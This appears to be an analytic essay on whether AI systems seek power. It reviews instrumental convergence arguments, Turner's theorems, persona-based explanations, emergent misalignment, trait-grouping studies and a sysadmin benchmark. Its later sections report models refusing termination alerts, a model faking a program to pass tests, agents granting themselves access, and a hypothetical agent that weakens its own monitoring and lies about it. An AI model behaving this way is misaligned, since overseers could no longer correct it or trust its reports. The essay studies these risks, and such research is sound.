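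Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known reasons to expect AI systems to seek power. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that a few means would help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar argument about power. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. Doubters such as Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell suspect that such fears come from reading human motives into machines. LeCun and Anthony Zador trace the human urge to dominate to our evolution as a social species, not to our intelligence.

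But Bostrom also warns against reading human motives into machines. His argument is meant to apply to any agent with goals, including people. In Block's terms, he treats power-seeking as a D property, one that agents that pursue goals competently will tend to have whatever they are made of. LeCun treats it as a realization property that people have because of their ancestry.

Even in people, the desire for power covers several motives. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) list 28 propensities, or behavioural tendencies as distinct from abilities. Following human psychology, they separate the need for power, a drive towards personal impact or control, from power as a value, the view that status and control are desirable ends. They add that nobody has yet shown whether this distinction holds for artificial agents. Bostrom's argument requires neither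 motive, because it concerns agents that want power only as a means.

### How much power, and at what cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument tends to run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals.
2. A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents will probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently.

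The fear of catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time and the risk of failure outweigh the benefits of the wealth. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

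So human behaviour, taken at face value, supports the second claim and counts against the third. Someone who projects from people to AI systems should expect the systems' ambition to be held in check by other values. But few people ever have a chance of unlimited power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence often predicts little, because in many situations no option gives more power than another in a relevant sense. Instrumental convergence predicts more if agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. The few people who have come close to such power are a badly biased sample, since most of them got there by seeking it.

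### One outcome against three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize Bostrom's idea mathematically. They studied environments with a finite number of states, each of which gives the agent some reward. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second takes it to a hallway with three rooms, and it can settle in any of them. The rewards for shutdown and for each room are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The agent is patient, so only where it ends up matters. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second button is the better choice with probability 3/4. With n rooms the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

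The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

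Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the shutdown state's reward averages 1/2, and the highest reward among the three rooms averages 3/4. The agent therefore has more power in the hallway than in the shutdown state.

Like Shepard's derivation of his generalization curve, the theorem does not depend on whether the agent has neurons or transistors. Both need further premises before they apply to a real system. For the theorem, one such premise is that the system chooses nearly optimally. Another is that its goals are as likely to favour any one outcome as any other. Turner and colleagues say that "most" in their theorem counts every reassignment equally, and that some reassignments may be more likely in practice because designers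 usually try to specify a good reward.

The two-button example shows how much depends on such premises.

| Assumption | Probability that the second button is better |
|---|---|
| The agent is patient, and all four places are equally likely to be best | 0.75 |
| The agent cares only about its next reward | 0.50 |
| Shutdown is 3 times as likely to be best as each room is | 0.50 |
| Shutdown is 10 times as likely to be best as each room is | 0.23 |
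| Shutdown is replaced by 9 sealed-off states, all equally likely to be best | 0.25 |

The second row follows because an agent with no patience compares shutdown only with the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. The third and fourth rows represent training that makes some goals more likely than others, which Thorstad argues is the normal case. In his example, he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping far more. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values among the outcomes would favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

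The last row comes from another of Thorstad's objections. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a clever agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. As with Goodman's "grue", much depends on the vocabulary, because the number of outcomes varies with how a modeller divides up the world.

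### Goals drawn at random

Gallow grants Bostrom that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could be. He then asks whether a rational Sia would be more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action, and he finds three biases. She tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later.

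The last of these resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power, although they may coincide in particular decisions. The biases can also conflict, because plans that keep many options open tend to leave more to chance. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would win in a case a reader had proposed. He also asked anyone who objected to his probability distribution over desires to say which one they preferred. That is a fair request, because a claim about what an AI system will "probably" want needs some account of how it gets its wants. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different doubt, about what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and whether existing accounts of promotion support the dangerous conclusion.

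Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with good behaviour. Thorstad notes, for example, that an agent might put itself in the best position to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation and say they don't yet understand when such policies disempower others.

Later theorems cover more than optimal policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one for decision-makers that can easily be redirected from one goal to another, and one for goals that agents learn in training. It also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. The usefulness of power therefore gives us good reason to expect a system to avoid shutdown if it has a long-term goal that shutdown would frustrate and values nothing more than that goal. The theorems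 give much less reason to think that a particular trained model has such a goal.

### Characters learned from text

Copying, which Millikan counts as a ground of induction, may connect people and language models more directly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while learning to predict text. For instance, predicting the next line of a story about two rival colleagues requires some representation of what each of them wants. Further training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

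On this view, a training example makes the model more like the sort of character who would have produced it. This would explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered. They fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the prompts in the training examples ask for insecure code, the broad change doesn't occur, because writing it on request is no sign of malice.

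Measurements of a model's activations fit this account. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found a feature in the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled its emergent misalignment. The same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The fine-tuning seems to have brought out a kind of character the model could already represent.

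In emergent misalignment, ambition appears together with malice, as it often does in fiction, which gives some reason to project from human characters to models. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to have familiar causes, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. But copying people also gives a reason for optimism, because the models learn from text in which most people don't try to rule the world and those who do are usually villains. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds.

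Some of the characters are AIs, and in many stories about AIs, machines seize control. A model learns early in its training as an assistant that it is an AI. When given the start of a sentence about its secret goal, Claude Opus 4 completed it with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that its training rewarded that goal. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the training text made the resulting assistant behave worse. Writing about power-seeking AI may therefore help to produce it, which is close to what Hacking said about classifying people. If AIs seek power for this reason, their behavior is not evidence that intelligent agents in general seek power.

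Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona accounts for a model's behaviour. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where every goal belongs to the character, to a network with alien goals of its own that merely plays the character. One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the neutral view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's text in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one example, the model chose the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

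### What training rewards

A model might also come to seek power because training has rewarded it for doing so. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random initial connections have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, without copying human games. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without any human character behind it.

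Reward, like natural selection, acts on effects. If extra access, extra time or less supervision helps a model complete its training tasks, and nothing penalises the model for seeking them, training will tend to strengthen that behaviour. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to pursue a resource that was useful in training, even where the resource no longer served its purpose.

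Thorstad doubts that this will happen on a dangerous scale in language models, because any current model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Marks and colleagues are less confident about the future. They expect much more reinforcement learning to give models more opportunity to acquire goals that don't belong to a persona. However, such training grew substantially during 2025, and they saw no clear sign that their account was becoming less useful.

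These explanations lead to different predictions. If models seek power because it is useful, self-preservation, resource acquisition and power-seeking should appear together wherever they would help. If models copy characters, power-seeking should come with the other traits of ambitious characters. If the cause is what training rewards, power-seeking should vary across training methods and developers.

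### Twenty-four traits in three models

*A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that go together in the text a model learned from. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested which traits go together in practice. They used Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, which has had no training as an assistant, as well as the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

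Researchers induced 24 traits in language models, one at a time, using up to four methods per model. They instructed the model to show the trait, put eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning to reward the trait. Another language model then scored the altered model on all 24 traits. Inducing one trait usually changed the others too, on average by about a quarter as much as the induced trait.

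Hunter and colleagues then asked how well one could have predicted these side effects of fine-tuning. The table shows the rank correlation between various predictions and the side effects. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
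| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 without a set theory | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |

One model is therefore a much better guide to another than people are, provided both were trained by the same method. Human psychology captures only about a fifth of the predictable variation (0.10 out of 0.48). Hunter and colleagues say it captures roughly half of the predictable signal because they compare it with the average correlation between pairs of models, 0.69. But the share of variation that a correlation explains is its square.

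The models may also be less alike than the 0.71 suggests. All three learned from the same examples, and two of them are versions of one model. Much of the effect of fine-tuning also did not depend on the trait (third row of the table). In Qwen3.5-9B, almost any fine-tuning moved the model back towards its base version, as if it were undoing some of the model's assistant training.

Human psychology also failed to predict the models' behavior in ways that matter for safety. Fine-tuning for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more compliant with harmful requests, while cooperative people tend to be agreeable and concerned for others. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient strongly increased self-preservation.

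Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of traits that rise and fall together, to 19 of the 24 traits. It produced three groups, which were similar in all three models. Power-seeking was in a group with narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a taste for risk. Each trait has a loading, which measures how strongly it goes with a group and is at most about 1 in size.

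| Trait | Loading on the group that contains power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.86 |
| Claiming superintelligence | 0.85 |
| Taste for risk | 0.83 |
| Power-seeking | 0.81 |
| Sycophancy | 0.73 |
| Claiming sentience | 0.54 |
| Resource acquisition | 0.51 |

Self-preservation did not belong to any of the groups, as its largest average loading was only 0.07 in magnitude. This fits poorly with the idea that models seek power because it is useful, since Bostrom's argument and Turner's theorem both treat survival as clearly useful too. The grouping fits copying better, because a grandiose character who seeks power and boasts of being superintelligent resembles one from a story. Sycophancy's place in the group is harder to explain, because few people think of megalomaniacs as flatterers.

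The evidence is not strong enough to rule out usefulness. The loading for self-preservation is an average over three models that grouped it differently, so it may have had larger loadings of opposite sign in different models. The tests also scored only short written answers, and a model that writes like a tyrant may not act like one when it controls a computer. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment once and relied on a single judge, though a second judge agreed with it closely. They could not find examples that displayed only one trait, so some of the grouping may come from the examples rather than the models. They also asked Claude to supply the human correlations from what is known of human psychology instead of measuring them.

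Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model points in the right direction but is far from complete, because it does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait have such different side effects. These differences are roughly what one would expect if training rewards shape behaviour directly. They also mean that a finding about a fine-tuned model may not carry over to one trained another way.

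### Seven models as system administrators

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, found that propensities estimated from one set of tasks helped to predict a model's behaviour on others. They studied four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red or blue, but not power-seeking. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested power-seeking by putting seven models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and giving them maintenance tasks that required no extra power. A language model judge looked for actions beyond what the task required, such as a model giving itself permanent access or hiding what it had done.

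The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.82 per cent. Human raters upheld 40 of these, lowering the rate to 1.43 per cent. The raters found no missed cases in a sample of the unflagged tasks, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that there were none among the rest. As a check, the researchers explicitly told one model to acquire privileges and resist being stopped, and the judge flagged all 40 of its runs. The test can therefore detect open power-seeking, but this check provides little evidence about whether it can detect concealed power-seeking.

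In some runs, a warning told the model that it would be terminated if it passed too few of its tests. If models seek power because it is useful, the warning should have raised the rate of flagged tasks. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks without the warning and 7 of 700 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the result neither supports nor refutes the prediction. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat: it went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly explained that it was doing so to get above the threshold.

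The models differed greatly. In some runs, a security alert told the model to abandon its work and gave a code that the instructions had announced. Refusing was another sign of trouble, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately from the judge's flags, as resistance to a change of goal.

| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Average score for resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
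| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly half of the flags. Much of its behaviour looks more like confusion than power-seeking, since it often started on the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it. A researcher who tested only Grok 4 Fast would have seen no power-seeking, but that model also gave up quickly on difficult tasks.

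The low overall rate depends on how one defines power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues include resisting termination in their definition, but their 1.82 per cent rate excludes refusals to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Claude took the alert as an attempt to trick it because the alert arrived as a message from the user. GPT-5.2 asked for a signed order, and Grok 4 treated the alert as an attempt to break its safety rules. Refusing to stop is therefore a functional kind with several realizers here. Knowing that Claude refuses gives some reason to check whether GPT-5.2 does, but a change that gets one model to stop need not work on the other.

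The tests also undermine Thorstad's reply about keys and chests. When GPT-5 mini could not build a program, it produced a fake that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. A model that can do this could presumably also explain why faking the program is wrong, so understanding a rule is not enough to make a model follow it.

The tasks had at most 25 turns each, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that this may be too little time for power-seeking to develop. The rate rose from 1.0 per cent in tasks of up to 5 turns to 8.7 per cent in those of 16 to 20 turns. All seven models are also older than the strongest ones now in use. A low rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence about a newer model that works on its own for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model, in limited internal use, failed in ways that existing tests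 had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

### Ambition or persistence

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent weakens the safety monitoring of its own work. When asked about it later, the agent falsely denies it. Its goal may have been to reduce oversight, or it may simply have pursued the task too single-mindedly.

This counts as power-seeking under a purely functional definition whichever explanation is right, because the agent ended up with less oversight than it was supposed to have. The cause still matters, because the two explanations support different projections. An agent that wants less oversight should also try to escape monitoring that doesn't hinder its work, and should hide this more carefully when somebody is likely to check. An agent that is merely too persistent should leave monitoring alone unless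 it is in the way, and should also push past obstacles unrelated to power, such as a missing file or a slow test. The false denial seems to favour the first explanation, but a model can also deny something because it has lost track of what it did or because a denial is what usually comes next in such a conversation.

Over-persistence is the less alarming explanation, but the behaviour could still be common if it is correct. OpenAI reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and many developers reward models for finishing long tasks. If over-persistence is the cause, we should expect similar incidents in other companies' agents with similar training, even if they have no ambition. If the cause is a character that resents supervision, a better way to predict such incidents would be to check whether a model shows that character's other traits.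 A single incident could not decide between these explanations, and a test that varied whether monitoring obstructed the task would be more informative than counting further cases.
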